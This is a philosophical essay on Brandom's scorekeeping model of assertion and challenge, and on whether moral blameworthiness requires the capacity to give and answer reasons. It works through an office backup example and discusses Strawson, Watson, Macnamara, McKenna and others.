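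The philosopher John MacFarlane wrote a small computer program, *GOGAR* (short for "the game of giving and asking for reasons"), to illustrate how scores change. It models making, challenging and disavowing an assertion. Brandom's rules for these acts are roughly as follows, for a scorekeeper K, a speaker S and a claim p. The rules for assertion and challenge follow Wanderer's summary.

**Assertion.** When S asserts p, K does five things:

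1. K adds p to S's commitments, along with everything that K thinks p commits S to.
2. K removes S's entitlement to any claim that is incompatible with S's commitments.
3. K treats S as entitled to p and to what follows from it, unless there is some reason not to, such as another commitment of S's that is incompatible with p.
4. K treats everyone else as entitled to p on S's authority, with the same exception, so that they may repeat it and refer any doubter to S.
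5. K notes that S must justify p if someone properly challenges it.

When someone properly challenges a speaker's claim, a scorekeeper suspends the speaker's entitlement to it, along with any entitlement that others took from the speaker. The speaker can answer by asserting something from which the claim follows, or by deferring to someone else who has asserted it. If the speaker does neither, the scorekeeper still treats the speaker as committed to the claim, but not as entitled to it.

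When a speaker disavows a claim, the scorekeeper removes it from the speaker's commitments, along with anything added only because of that claim. The speaker no longer has to defend the claim, and others can no longer cite the speaker's word in support of it.

Rule 3 gives the speaker the benefit of the doubt. If she had to establish her entitlement to every claim before making it, she would need a reason for the claim, a reason for that reason, and so on forever. Brandom avoids this regress by requiring her to justify a claim only when someone properly challenges it. If a customer demands proof that the firm's computers exist, for example, the challenge is improper and the staff may reasonably ignore it.

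Being entitled to a claim differs from being right. Brandom likens asking whether a speaker was entitled to an assertion to asking whether she is blameworthy for making it, and he separates both questions from whether the assertion is true. If someone had tampered with the backup program so that it always reported success, the colleague could be entitled to say that the backup was complete even though it wasn't.

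MacFarlane acknowledges that his program simplifies a good deal. It covers only part of the third chapter of *Making It Explicit*, and it assumes that all the agents are within earshot of one another, so that everyone can inherit entitlement from everyone else's assertions. In a real office, someone who heard the colleague's claim but was out when she withdrew it may keep repeating it and refer anyone who doubts it to her. The program also doesn't model perception or action, such as reading a log or wiping a disk, because Brandom leaves these to his fourth chapter.

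### "The backup is complete"

Suppose the car-rental firm is moving its data from an old disk to a new server. The colleague starts a backup program and watches until it displays a completion message. Then she tells the others, "The backup is complete." They all understand this to mean that the program has copied everything it was set to copy.

Two people are listening. The owner believes that the program copies the whole disk and records an error only if it fails to copy something. An engineer, who set the program up, knows that he told it to skip a folder of scanned driving licences, and that it records an error each time it does so. He also saw the colleague watching it finish. The owner opens the log and says that it shows an error. The colleague hasn't read the log and does not know about the folder, so she takes her claim back. The engineer says nothing throughout. These are the two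 scores for the colleague:

| Move | The owner's score for her | The engineer's score for her |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | Not committed to any claim about the backup, and not known to be entitled to one | Not committed, but entitled to say that the backup is complete, because she saw it finish |
| She says, "The backup is complete." | Committed to this, and so to there being a copy of everything on the disk; entitled to both by default | Committed to this, and so to there being a copy of everything except the licences; entitled to both |
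| The owner says, "The log shows an error." | Still committed to both claims; entitled to neither unless she can answer | Still committed to both claims, and still entitled to both |
| She says, "Then I take it back." | Committed to neither claim and entitled to neither | Committed to neither claim, but still entitled to make both |

The scores that the owner and the engineer keep differ from the colleague's first words onwards. Both heard the same sentence and agree about its meaning, but each works out its consequences using what he or she already believes about the program. The owner's remark about the log changes only the owner's score, because only the owner thinks an error conflicts with a complete backup. The engineer does not regard the remark as a proper challenge, so in his view the colleague gave up a claim she was entitled to keep.

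The moves also change other people's scores. After the colleague's first remark, the owner could have told a customer that the firm had a second copy of his booking, and referred him to the colleague if he asked how she knew. She can no longer do this once she has seen the log. The engineer may still say that the backup is complete, but after the withdrawal he can't cite the colleague's word and has to rely on the program's report.

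Withdrawing the claim that the backup is complete does not commit the colleague to saying that it is incomplete, so she has nothing to defend if the owner asks her what is missing. But she still made the claim. If a customer had already discarded his own copy of a booking because of it, the owner could fairly ask her why she made it.

Brandom thinks that each scorekeeper distinguishes what a speaker takes herself to be committed to from what she is really committed to, and that nobody's way of drawing this distinction is privileged, not even the whole community's. Wu argues that this gives Brandom objectivity in a weak sense, but that even weak objectivity does not fit his claim that attitudes create statuses. For example, if everyone at the firm shared the owner's belief about the program, they would all agree that the colleague had lost her entitlement, and they would all be mistaken about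 what the error meant. Brandom can say that a better-informed scorekeeper would correct them. But that scorekeeper would be better informed because she knew how the engineer set up the program, and the setup does not depend on anyone's score.

### Doubts about the rules

If the engineer had explained that the error concerned only the licences, the colleague should have got her entitlement back. Schaefer (2016), in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning*, argues that Brandom's account does not allow for this. In his example, we conclude that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, drop the conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin, and may take it up again if we learn that Tweety has a jetpack.

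The rules stated above have this problem. Suppose the owner treats "the log shows an error" and "the backup is complete" as incompatible. The colleague can see the log, so she is committed to there being an error, and by rule 2 she cannot be entitled to call the backup complete. When the engineer explains the error, the colleague is still committed to it. She only gains a further commitment, which under the rules cannot cancel an incompatibility. The natural repair is to make incompatibility depend on everything else the scorekeeper accepts, so that the owner stops counting the error against the backup once she knows about the folder. That seems to describe what people do, but it makes scorekeeping much harder, because any new information may change which claims the owner should treat as incompatible.

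Brandom presents commitment and entitlement as close relatives of obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this comparison cannot be right and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. At least one difference is clear, since we normally assume that people are permitted to do what they are obliged to do, but the gambler is committed to his claim about the horse without being entitled to it. Someone might also say that being committed to the consequences of a claim is only a matter of logic. If the backup finished at noon, then it started before noon, and we can explain why without mentioning duties.

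This matters for step 3 of the argument, which requires that participants be *bound* by something. The duty to justify a claim when challenged is a better candidate than the link between a claim and its consequences. If the owner asks the colleague how she knows that the backup is complete, and she shrugs and keeps telling customers that it is, she has failed to do something she ought to do, and logic alone doesn't explain that failure.

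### The parrot that says "red"

Someone could train a parrot to say "It is red" whenever it sees something red. Brandom calls this a reliable differential responsive disposition, meaning a steady tendency to respond differently to different things. Wu lists other examples from Brandom, including iron, which rusts in wet surroundings but not in dry ones, and a thermometer, which gives different readings at different temperatures. If such a disposition were enough for having concepts, iron would have the concept of wetness. Brandom wants to know what a person who reports colours has that the parrot lacks. It can't be accuracy, since a good parrot might be more accurate than a colour-blind man.

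He answers that the person's report has a place among other claims. If the colleague says that the warning light is red, she is committed to its being coloured and not green, and she may also conclude that the server needs attention. If someone points out that the whole room is under a red lamp, she will see that this counts against what she said. The parrot makes the same sound but does none of these things. It would say "It is green" a moment later if that sound had earned it a nut. The owner could still learn from the parrot that the light is red, as she learns the temperature from a thermometer. But she would be relying on her own knowledge that the bird is reliable, and if anyone doubted her claim, she would have to defend it herself.

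A trainer might respond by also teaching the parrot to say "coloured" after "red" and to fall silent when someone says "red lamp". But these are regular responses too, so by the gerrymandering argument they fit many rules besides the ones she has in mind. It is hard to say how much more she would have to teach the bird before listeners ought to treat it as making claims. Brandom says little to settle this, because he is more interested in what separates concept users from everything else than in the cases in between.

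Some human beings are in-between cases too. Millson's *How to Ask a Question in the Space of Reasons* (2014) begins with his one-year-old daughter. He makes an assertion when he says "Hazel has chickenpox", but she wouldn't be asserting anything if she made the same sounds. Nobody would add a commitment to her score, because she couldn't defend the claim or use it as a reason for keeping Hazel at home. People will start to hold her to such remarks when she is a few years older.

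### Committing oneself to act

The moves described so far are all claims about how things are. People are blamed mostly for what they do, so the account also has to cover action. Brandom extends it with practical commitments, which Wanderer describes as commitments to make a claim true. His example is a pilot who says, "I shall pull back on the yoke." The remark can be the conclusion of reasoning, as in "the light is flashing, so I shall pull back on the yoke", and it can lead directly to her pulling it.

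Suppose the colleague says, "I will wipe the old disk," and, when asked why, answers, "The backup is complete, and we need the space." Her answer bases the plan partly on her earlier claim about the backup, so anyone who challenges the claim also challenges the plan. When she takes the claim back, she loses this justification for wiping the disk. She has not yet withdrawn the plan, however, and the owner may want to hear her do so. The engineer's score is different. He accepts that the backup is complete, but he thinks she was never entitled to the plan, because wiping the disk would destroy the only copy of the licences.

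Unlike a claim, a practical commitment can be broken. If the colleague says that the backup is complete and it isn't, her claim is wrong, but if she says that she will wipe the disk and then goes home without doing it, her conduct is at fault. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he puts in his basket. If the man takes margarine when butter is on his list, he has bought the wrong thing, but if the detective records the margarine as "butter", the mistake is in the detective's notes.

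Brandom adds that practical commitments do not pass from one person to another as claims do. When the colleague says that the backup is complete, she licenses the engineer to say so too. When she says that she will wipe the disk, she licenses him to predict that she will, but not to wipe it himself.

A person can also have a practical commitment without announcing it. Wanderer explains that people in Brandom's simplest practice do not yet have the word "I", but when they see a pilot pull back on the yoke, they can treat her act as a commitment of hers, and so as intentional. She may later learn to describe her own acts in the same way. In the original case, the colleague deletes the booking records without telling anybody. On Brandom's account, she still takes on a commitment by deleting them on purpose, and the owner can ask her to justify it.

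The firm's checking rule can enter the colleague's score even though she never promised to follow it and may not care about it. Brandom discusses a bank employee who reasons that he works at a bank and is going to work, so he shall wear a tie. Someone who accepts this as good reasoning accepts it for every employee of the bank, whether or not they like ties. The colleague could reason in the same way, "I work here, so I shall check this file before I delete it." If the owner thinks this is good reasoning for anyone on the staff, she will treat the colleague as bound to check, whatever the colleague wants. This is a plausible account of how people apply a workplace rule. It also gives the scorekeeper a large role, since the colleague is bound in the owner's score because the owner accepts the inference.

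### Why the game needs questions

Brandom's name for his game mentions *asking* for reasons, yet he thinks people could play it without asking anything. In its simplest form, he suggests, a player challenges a claim by asserting something incompatible with it. Millson, in *Queries and Assertions in Minimally Discursive Practices*, argues that a game like this would break down, because these five claims cannot all be true:

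1. Players can challenge a claim only by asserting something incompatible with it.
2. If one claim is incompatible with another, the second is incompatible with the first.
3. Players can challenge a challenge.
4. A legitimate challenge cancels the default entitlement of the claim it is aimed at.
5. A legitimate challenge obliges the speaker to justify that claim.

Suppose the colleague says the backup is complete and the owner, who hasn't looked at the log, replies, "No, some records are missing." A new employee with no view of her own hears them both and at first treats both as entitled to what they said. But the two claims are incompatible, so each is a challenge to the other and cancels the other's entitlement. Only someone entitled to a challenge can oblige another person to answer it, so neither the owner nor the colleague has to give a reason. Millson calls this a justificatory stalemate.

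The owner could end the stalemate by producing the log. Millson replies that the owner would then be volunteering a reason she did not owe. The rules permit players to justify themselves unasked, but the game was supposed to include a duty to justify, and so far no player has that duty.

A better reply is that a scorekeeper rarely comes to a dispute with no relevant beliefs. If the new employee had seen an empty folder on the server an hour earlier, she might deny the colleague's entitlement from the start, and then the owner's remark would be a legitimate challenge in her score. So assertions can sometimes create a duty to give reasons, and Millson's five claims conflict only when the scorekeeper has no beliefs that favor either side. But this reply makes the duty depend too heavily on what bystanders happen to believe. Normally, if someone asks the colleague how she knows that the backup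 is complete, she owes an answer even if nobody present doubts that it is.

Millson therefore rejects the first claim and adds questions to the game. "How do you know?" does not contradict "the backup is complete", so the person asking it has no rival claim to defend. If the question is proper, it suspends the colleague's entitlement until she answers it. To answer, she has to say something that would entitle the owner to make the claim too, or refer the owner to someone else who has made it. Repeating the claim is not enough. She can also reject the question by showing that she never made the claim or by pointing out that the owner has been telling customers the same thing.

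The second way of rejecting a question comes from Millson's condition that nobody may ask for reasons for a claim if she already takes herself to be entitled to it. This condition suits people who want information, but it is too strict for much of ordinary life. An auditor who has just checked that the backup is complete may still ask the colleague how she knows it is, because he wants to find out whether *she* had good grounds. Millson recognises that exam questions work differently from requests for information, and a similar exception for requests for reasons would remove the difficulty.

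Millson concludes in his dissertation that anyone who can make assertions must also be able to ask questions, and vice versa. For the participation condition, the ability to answer questions is more obviously important than the ability to ask them. Even if a colleague never asked anyone for a reason, the owner could still ask her why she had deleted the records.

Questions also differ from most of the scorekeeping described so far because they are addressed to someone. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that Brandom's scorekeeper resembles a member of an audience, who assesses what a speaker says but does not expect an answer from her. Wanderer reports that Brandom accepted this description of his model. The engineer is such a scorekeeper, since he keeps a full and accurate score for the colleague without speaking to her. Wanderer thinks the model needs people who address one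 another as "you", and Millson reaches a similar view by adding a third attitude, addressing, to Brandom's two attitudes of attributing a commitment and acknowledging one. The colleague need not do anything about the engineer's silent opinion of her, and may never learn of it. But if the owner asks her directly why she said the backup was complete, anything she does next, even turning back to her screen, will count as either accepting or refusing the demand for a reason.

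## Blame as a demand for an answer

That evening the colleague wipes the old disk. She has taken back her claim that the backup is complete, but she never dropped her plan to free the space, and she assumes the error in the log was trivial. The bookings are safe on the new server, but the scanned driving licences existed only on the old disk, so the firm has lost them. Its customers will have to send them in again.

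The next morning the owner asks her why she did it. She can't take back the wiping as she could her claim about the backup, so she can only explain it, or admit that it was wrong, apologise and help write to the customers. The scorekeeping rules explain why she owes the owner a reason, but not why anyone should resent her for lacking one. Step 1 of the argument connects that obligation to resentment by treating blame as a demand for an answer.

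### Resentment and the objective attitude

Strawson based his 1962 lecture on the familiar observation that people care a great deal about others' attitudes towards them. If a man treads on a woman's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but she will not resent it in the same way. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes, and holds that they rest on a demand for some degree of goodwill from other people. Indignation rests on the same demand, made on behalf of someone else.

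People can show that resentment is out of place by offering an excuse or claiming an exemption. An excuse shows that the person met the demand after all. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, imagines an airline passenger whose neighbour spills a drink on her. She has no reason to resent him if turbulence caused the spill, but she does if he caught her eye, smirked and poured it on her. An exemption, such as "he's only a child", shows that the demand was unsuitable for this person. Strawson regards offering and accepting excuses as an essential part of ordinary relationships, so an owner who excuses the colleague still treats her as someone who has to answer for what she does.

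People tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards someone they exempt. They see him as someone to manage, cure or train. They may fear him, pity him or even love him in some ways, but they do not resent him. They can talk to him and even negotiate with him, Strawson writes, but "you cannot reason with him". This remark is the closest Strawson comes to stating the participation condition.

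Strawson adds, however, that people can take the objective attitude towards normal adults too, as a refuge from the strains of involvement or out of curiosity. Suppose the owner gets so tired of the colleague's carelessness that she stops arguing, cancels the colleague's login and thinks of her as a fault to work around. The colleague is no less blameworthy than before. So the attitude people take doesn't determine whether someone is blameworthy, and we need to know what makes an attitude the right one. Strawson mentions an incapacity for ordinary adult relationships but says little about what it consists in. Russell (2017), in *Michael McKenna, Conversation and Responsibility*, a review of McKenna's 2012 book, reports that McKenna sees this as a significant gap.

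One way to fill the gap is to say that exempted people do not belong to the moral community. Robert Wallace objects that Strawson's theory then seems to limit responsibility to people who are in fact members. Read that way, the theory supports the participation version of the condition, or even the recognition version if membership depends on acceptance by others. Strawson's remarks about children fit the participation version better. He thinks parents can take neither attitude in its pure form toward a small child, and he describes their dealings with her as rehearsals that gradually turn into real performances. The three-year-old who has to say sorry for deleting the records is rehearsing in this sense.

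Gary Watson filled the gap differently in "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987). Holton points out in *Free Will XI*, lecture notes on Watson's paper, that Strawson can easily explain excuses, because resentment is a reaction to a lack of goodwill and an excuse shows that goodwill was not lacking. Exemptions are harder to explain, since a three-year-old may delete the records out of pure spite. Watson answers that to express resentment is to address a demand to the wrongdoer, which makes sense only if the wrongdoer can understand it. This supports the capacity version. Watson also saw that his answer could have an unwelcome consequence. If a person's evil runs so deep that he can't understand moral demands at all, his evil becomes its own excuse, as McKenna's *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998) puts Watson's conclusion.

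### What a demand requires of the person who receives it

Several philosophers have turned Watson's idea into an argument about what abilities a responsible agent must have. Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, sets out the form that their arguments share:

1. A morally responsible agent is someone eligible for blame.
2. Whoever blames a wrongdoer addresses the wrongdoer.
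3. So only someone eligible to be an addressee is eligible for blame.
4. An addressee must have the capacities needed to respond in the way the address calls for.
5. Blame calls for the wrongdoer to feel guilt and to express it by apologising and making amends, which takes moral competence, the ability to appreciate the moral significance of what one has done.
6. So morally responsible agents must have moral competence.

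Eligibility for blame is only a minimum qualification for blameworthiness, since a competent person who has done nothing wrong is eligible but not blameworthy. Macnamara explains what an addressee is by contrasting a radio bulletin, which is for anyone who cares to listen, with a mother's demand that her children clean their rooms. If their grandmother overhears the demand and cleans the rooms herself, the mother has not got what she asked for, because the demand was addressed to the children. Macnamara supports the claim that an addressee must have certain capacities by comparing this role with others. For example, a man who cannot make a promise cannot be a bridegroom.

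Stephen Darwall's version, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), concerns authority. He thinks that some reasons exist only because one person has the standing to make a demand of another. The owner's demand that the colleague account for the wiped disk gives her such a reason, but the same words from a passer-by would not. The demand is appropriate only if she can recognise that the owner has the standing to make it, and can act on it for that reason. Darwall insists that a demand on someone who could never do this is inappropriate whether or not it would work. Macnamara illustrates the point with J. L. Austin's example of a man who promises a donkey a carrot. Even if he hands over the carrot, he has not kept a promise, because a donkey cannot be promised anything.

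Darwall's argument supports only the capacity version of the condition, since a person may be able to recognise a demand without ever having answered one. It also leaves a mismatch, because Darwall, Watson and Macnamara all take blame to call for an acknowledgment of fault, while the participation condition is about giving and asking for reasons. If the colleague feels guilty and spends her weekend writing to every customer, she has responded well to the blame without giving anybody a reason.

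A defender can reply that guilt already involves reasons. To feel guilty about the licences, the colleague has to think that she did wrong. That thought conflicts with "I did everything I could", and she should give up the thought that she did wrong if she learns that the engineer had a copy of the manager's instructions telling her to wipe the disk at once. A dog can cringe when its master shouts without having any thought that is connected to others in these ways. I think this reply is right, but it depends mainly on Brandom's account of what it takes to have a concept, and little on the idea that blame has an addressee.

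### Blame as a turn in a conversation

Michael McKenna brings reasons in more directly. In *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012) he models blame on a conversation, which Russell divides, following him, into three stages:

- **Moral contribution.** The colleague wipes the disk. She need not mean anything by it, but her act opens the possibility of a conversation about its moral value.
- **Moral address.** The owner replies by directing resentment at her.
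- **Moral account.** The colleague responds with an excuse, a justification or an admission.

A competent speaker must be able to interpret other speakers, because she can't judge the significance of her own words without some idea of how others will take them. McKenna thinks the same holds for action. The colleague can't appreciate what it means to wipe a disk full of customers' documents unless she can see how the customers will take it, and for that she must know what it is to hold someone responsible. This supports a demanding form of the capacity version, which requires her to be able to call others to account as well as to answer them. It also gives the ability to ask for reasons a larger part in blameworthiness than the scorekeeping rules did.

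For McKenna, though, conversation is an analogy, and all three stages could take place without words. For example, one dog takes another's food, the second snarls, and the first lowers its head. Russell suggests that what matters may be the language that responsible agents actually use to state, interpret and distinguish norms. A defender of the participation condition needs something like this suggestion, because requiring only a resemblance to conversation would not exclude the dogs.

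### Answering for a judgment

Angela Smith holds that people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgments about what matters, because it makes sense to ask them to justify those judgments. Her best-known example is forgetting a close friend's birthday. Nobody chooses to forget, but the friend can still fairly ask for an explanation, since people tend to remember what they care about. Similarly, the colleague never decided to be careless with the licences, but her assumption that the error was trivial suggests that she did not think other people's documents were worth a minute's checking.

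T. M. Scanlon held a similar view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), arguing that moral criticism calls on a person to justify a judgment or admit that it was faulty. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), however, he described blame as a change in one's attitudes towards someone because of the attitudes shown in her conduct. He denied that blame in this sense is communication "even incipiently" (quoted in Macnamara), although expressing it is. Scanlon therefore rejects step 1, but he still gives a good reason to think that blameworthy people must be answerable. If an act is blameworthy only when it reflects a judgment about reasons, and people can always ask for the grounds of such a judgment, then answerability is necessary for blameworthiness whether or not blame addresses anybody. Like Smith's view, this supports the capacity version, since someone can hold a judgment that others could question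 even if nobody ever does.

David Shoemaker thinks that Smith and Scanlon conflate different kinds of responsibility. He distinguishes attributability, which concerns a person's character, from answerability, and both from accountability. As Kiener reports, Shoemaker ties answerability to the quality of a person's judgment. An act reflects her judgment if she afterwards stands by her reason for it, or if it makes sense for her to look back at how she decided and change it. Accountability, the kind of responsibility that makes resentment fitting, depends on the quality of her regard for other people.

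Two versions of the colleague show the difference. One thinks hard about the customers but misunderstands the log, while the other never thinks about the customers. Both can answer for their decisions and have something to learn from those decisions, but only the careless one shows too little regard for anybody. The participation condition allows the thoughtful one to be answerable without being a fitting target of resentment. Someone who showed poor regard for others but had no judgments that anyone could ask her to defend would threaten the condition. If such people exist and resentment towards them is fitting, step 4 is false. Shoemaker's separation of the two kinds of responsibility at least makes this possible.

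In *A Theory of Freedom* (2001), Philip Pettit argues that an agent is free to the extent that she is fit to be held responsible, and that this fitness consists in what he calls discursive control. To have discursive control, she must be able to reason with others about what to think and do. She must also have relationships in which others let her use that ability and do not silence, threaten or ignore her. Pettit's account is therefore more demanding than the capacity version and has some of the appeal of the recognition version. It also has some of the recognition version's problems, since the staff could reduce the colleague's discursive control by refusing to listen to her. Pettit can avoid this by considering only her situation when she acted. Even then, a person whom everyone has long ignored may know perfectly well that she should not destroy the customers' documents.

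### From rules of assertion to moral rules

Even if the rules for making claims bind the colleague, it does not follow that moral rules do. A player in a medieval disputation might be able to keep perfect track of his commitments, but if he slipped, his opponent would have no reason to resent him, because losing an argument is not a moral offence.

Strictly, the participation condition survives this objection, because it doesn't say that everyone in the practice can be blameworthy. But a defender still needs to explain how the ability to give reasons for claims contributes to being bound by moral norms. Brandom begins to explain this. Besides the bank employee and his tie, he discusses someone who decides not to repeat some gossip because doing so would harm a person to no purpose. This reasoning works like the employee's, except that it applies to people whatever their job. So the owner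 can treat the colleague as bound by "wiping the disk would harm the customers, so I shall not wipe it". This shows how moral norms can enter one person's score for another, but not that the owner's score is right if the colleague sincerely sees no merit in the inference.

In *Stereoscopic Vision* (2007), Mark Lance and Heath White ask what it is to *take* something to be a person, and then when it is appropriate to do so. They trace the distinctions between persons and non-persons, agents and patients, and subjects and mere objects to a difference between two sorts of material inference, one expressed by indicative conditionals and the other by subjunctive conditionals. A material inference is one that is good because of its content, such as the inference from rain to wet streets.

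Suppose that only the colleague and the engineer had access to the old disk, and the owner finds it blank. The owner can reasonably infer, "If she didn't wipe it, he did." But "if she hadn't wiped it, he would have" is probably false, since the engineer knew about the licences. The owner uses the indicative conditional to work out what happened, and the subjunctive to consider what depended on the colleague's act. Anyone who holds the colleague responsible needs to think in both ways. Lance and White argue that the difference bears on causation, freedom and personhood, and they end with a pragmatic argument for believing in persons.

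Lance and White ask when it is *appropriate* to take something to be a person, so they need not say that a colleague would stop being a person if her coworkers ignored her. Their approach also lets inferentialists explain agency in terms of reasoning, without a separate theory of the will. But being a person in this sense does not by itself involve owing other people goodwill. To explain blame, inferentialists would have to add something like Strawson's claim that people who deal with one another as persons demand goodwill from each other.

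Kiener's example of the lorry driver suggests another connection. The driver may need to say only that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident. But if he dismisses the child's death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, others can blame him for disregarding the parents. The duty to answer is a moral duty here, because someone who has suffered a harm is entitled to ask about it. The colleague also commits a further wrong, beyond the loss of the licences, if she shrugs and turns back to her screen. This connection covers only what people do after a harm, however, and the colleague was blameworthy before anyone asked her anything.

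### Blame that nobody hears

The owner might resent the colleague for weeks and never mention it. Scanlon objects to step 1 on the grounds that such blame is a private state of mind and so communicates nothing. Watson called the reactive attitudes "incipient" forms of communication, but Macnamara complains that this label names the difficulty more than it resolves it.

Her own reply distinguishes a message from the act of sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while it is still in the garage. It represents people as keeping off the lawn, and its function is to get them to do so. On the theory of functions she adopts, an effect counts as a thing's function if earlier things of that kind often had the effect and this helps explain why things of that kind still exist. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, which helped their owners survive and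 reproduce.

Macnamara argues that resentment has the function of producing guilt. On her account, resentment shows in people's faces, and in the past it often made wrongdoers feel guilty. Guilt led them to apologise and repair their relationships, which held communities together. Children who grew up in those communities learned to care about moral values, and so came to feel resentment when others flouted them. Macnamara admits that the direct evidence is thin. Experiments have found that angry faces and fearful faces both produce fear, but she cites none showing that resentful faces produce guilt. She also grants that people often meet resentment with resentment.

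Even if resentment has this function, it does not follow that blame is unfitting when it cannot serve that function. Macnamara points out that someone can use a stapler, whose function is to fasten papers, to hold a door open. Nothing goes wrong in that case. To show that something does go wrong when we blame a person who can't respond, she needs the further claim that such a person is ineligible for the role. She concedes that a full defence of this claim would require a theory of eligibility, which she does not yet have.

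McKenna gives priority to public blame and explains private blame in terms of it. Russell objects that this confuses the justification of blame with the justification of expressing it. If the colleague is seriously ill, the owner may be right both to resent her and to keep quiet. Russell adds that victims of serious wrongs often don't want to talk to the wrongdoer. They may want other people to affirm that the act was wrong, and he thinks there is a good case for treating this as the primary form of expressed blame.

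Matthew Talbert and Smith have developed this thought by describing blame as protest. Talbert holds that a person can protest simply to affirm her own moral standing, without trying to change the wrongdoer's mind. Smith thinks that blame does seek a moral reply, but that the reply may come from the rest of the community. Macnamara answers that resentment can have two audiences, like an open letter addressed to one person and published for everyone. That seems true of many cases, but it is harder to believe of a victim who has told her friends everything and hopes never to hear from the wrongdoer again.

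A defender of the participation condition does better to weaken step 1, so that blaming someone means regarding her as *owing* an answer for breaking a norm, whether or not one demands it. Similarly, a creditor can believe he is owed money without ever asking for it, or complain to his friends instead of the debtor. The weaker version covers the owner's silent resentment and a victim's wish to have nothing more to do with the person who wronged her. The rest of the argument needs only a small change, since a person can't owe an answer for breaking a norm that never bound her.

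### Blaming the dead

Suppose the colleague dies before anybody discovers that the licences are gone. The owner may still blame her. Macnamara accepts that on her account this blame misfires, because the dead cannot respond. She says the blame seems fitting only because it correctly represents the dead person as having done wrong while alive, and she advises against putting much weight on such unusual cases.

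This concession would create a problem for defenders of the participation condition, because they cannot use Campbell's argument from people's judgments about the distant past and then dismiss the same judgments when they count against step 1. McKenna's account fits ordinary opinion better. As Russell describes it, he analyses blame for the dead in terms of how the blamer would address them if they were present. But a living person who can never meet the colleague might also imagine reproaching a thermostat that had learned to talk, so McKenna has to explain why only some of these imaginary conversations count.

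The weaker version of step 1 can meet this objection. The colleague came to owe an answer when she wiped the disk, and at that time she was able to give one. Her death prevents her from answering, but it does not show that she never owed an answer. This version requires that the agent was a participant, or capable of being one, when she acted, so an adult who loses the power of speech the day after committing a crime can also be blameworthy.

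### Refusal, and ill will without a reply

Some people could answer but never will. Talbert's example is a prisoner in a concentration camp who condemns the guards. He argues that her condemnation has a point even if it fails to move them, and that this point can't depend on the remote chance that they will change at the last minute. Watson replied that hardened people like these, unlike psychopaths as he understands them, have moral feelings that they have suppressed or restricted to their own circle, and that a few of them eventually return to the moral point of view. Macnamara adds that the argument requires only that the person be capable of responding, as the guards are, and not that blame succeed. The example therefore counts against theories that justify blame by the wrongdoer's response, but not against step 1.

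Other philosophers do not require a blameworthy person to be able to reply, because they locate blameworthiness in the ill will or indifference from which the person acts. Nomy Arpaly, for example, holds that people are blameworthy for wrong acts that show too little moral concern. On a view like hers, the colleague's indifference to the customers is enough to make her blameworthy, whether or not she can discuss it. This view is a serious rival even to the weaker version of step 1, and it has the advantage of explaining why excuses work.

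Much depends on what counts as ill will. A jealous dog that tears up its owner's slippers might be called hostile, but few people would think it blameworthy. The natural explanation is that the dog's hostility involves no judgment that its owner's interests do not count. The colleague's indifference does seem to involve a judgment that the customers' interests do not count, and Smith would say that others can ask the colleague to justify it. So the two views agree in most ordinary cases.

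The capacity and participation versions differ over someone who can recognise another person's needs but has never exchanged reasons with anybody. Suppose the woman who has lived alone on her island since infancy finds an unconscious sailor on the beach. She can see that he will die without water, but she takes his flask to save herself a walk to the spring. If she really understands what the water means to him, she shows as much disregard as the colleague did, and it is hard to see why never having exchanged reasons with anyone should clear her of blame. A defender of the capacity version can accept that she is blameworthy if she could learn to answer for what she did. A defender of the participation version has to deny either that she is blameworthy or that someone with her history could understand what she was doing.

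## Psychopaths, outsiders and people who cannot speak

The islander who takes the sailor's flask has never exchanged a reason with anybody. Other adults stand outside the practice in different ways, or seem to:

- A stroke has left a woman unable to speak or write, though she still runs her own household. She waits for her sister to leave the room and takes money from her sister's purse.
- A driver knocks down a cyclist and drives on. When the police and the cyclist's family ask why he did not stop, he says nothing, then or ever.
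- A shipwrecked stranger comes ashore among people whose language, courts and customs he knows nothing about. He stabs a fisherman and takes his boat.

Whether a psychopath, an outsider or a person who cannot speak can be blameworthy depends on whether the condition requires the ability to take part in the practice, actual participation, or both participation and acceptance by other participants.

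| | Capacity version | Participation version | Recognition version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman without speech | Yes, if following reasons is enough and she need not voice them | Yes, if her life before the stroke counts | Only if others still treat her as having reasons |
| Silent driver | Yes | Yes, if his earlier conversations count | Yes, since others treat him as owing an answer |
| Islander | Yes, if she could learn to answer | No | No, at least until the sailor wakes |
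| Stranger | Yes | Yes, unless he must share a practice with his victim | Depends on whose acceptance counts |

The silent driver is the easiest case. No version of the condition requires him to answer for this particular act, and if one did, anyone could escape blame by keeping quiet. He would be a harder case if he had learned to understand speech but had never made a claim. He might still follow every argument around him and know what each speaker was committed to, so a defender of the participation version would have to decide whether listening counts as taking part.

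People who lose their speech can sometimes still take part in the practice. Griffin (2018), in *Brandom and the brutes*, points out that people make assertions by shaking their heads or putting a thumb up, and that a child who knows where her friend is hiding can tell the seeker by pointing. So the sister could probably get some kind of answer. But a severe stroke may also destroy the woman's understanding of other people's words, and then neither sister can put an objection to the other. If the capacity version requires the ability to *exchange* reasons, it exempts her from blame from the day of the stroke onwards. That is hard to accept, because she understood theft before she fell ill and nothing suggests that she has forgotten what it is.

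On the participation version, her past participation can count. But suppose she has a twin who never had any language and who understands just as much about purses and sisters. If such a person is possible, the two women could do the same thing with the same understanding, and only the one who once had language could be blameworthy. On the recognition version, other people's contempt again becomes an excuse, since families sometimes talk about a relative who cannot speak as if she were not in the room.

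The recognition version also gives the wrong result about the islander. Suppose the sailor wakes, sees his flask in her hand and resents her for taking it. If she is blameworthy because he treats her as answerable, her act becomes blameworthy some hours after she did it. If he instead dies of thirst, her act never becomes blameworthy, so she can avoid being blameworthy by letting him die.

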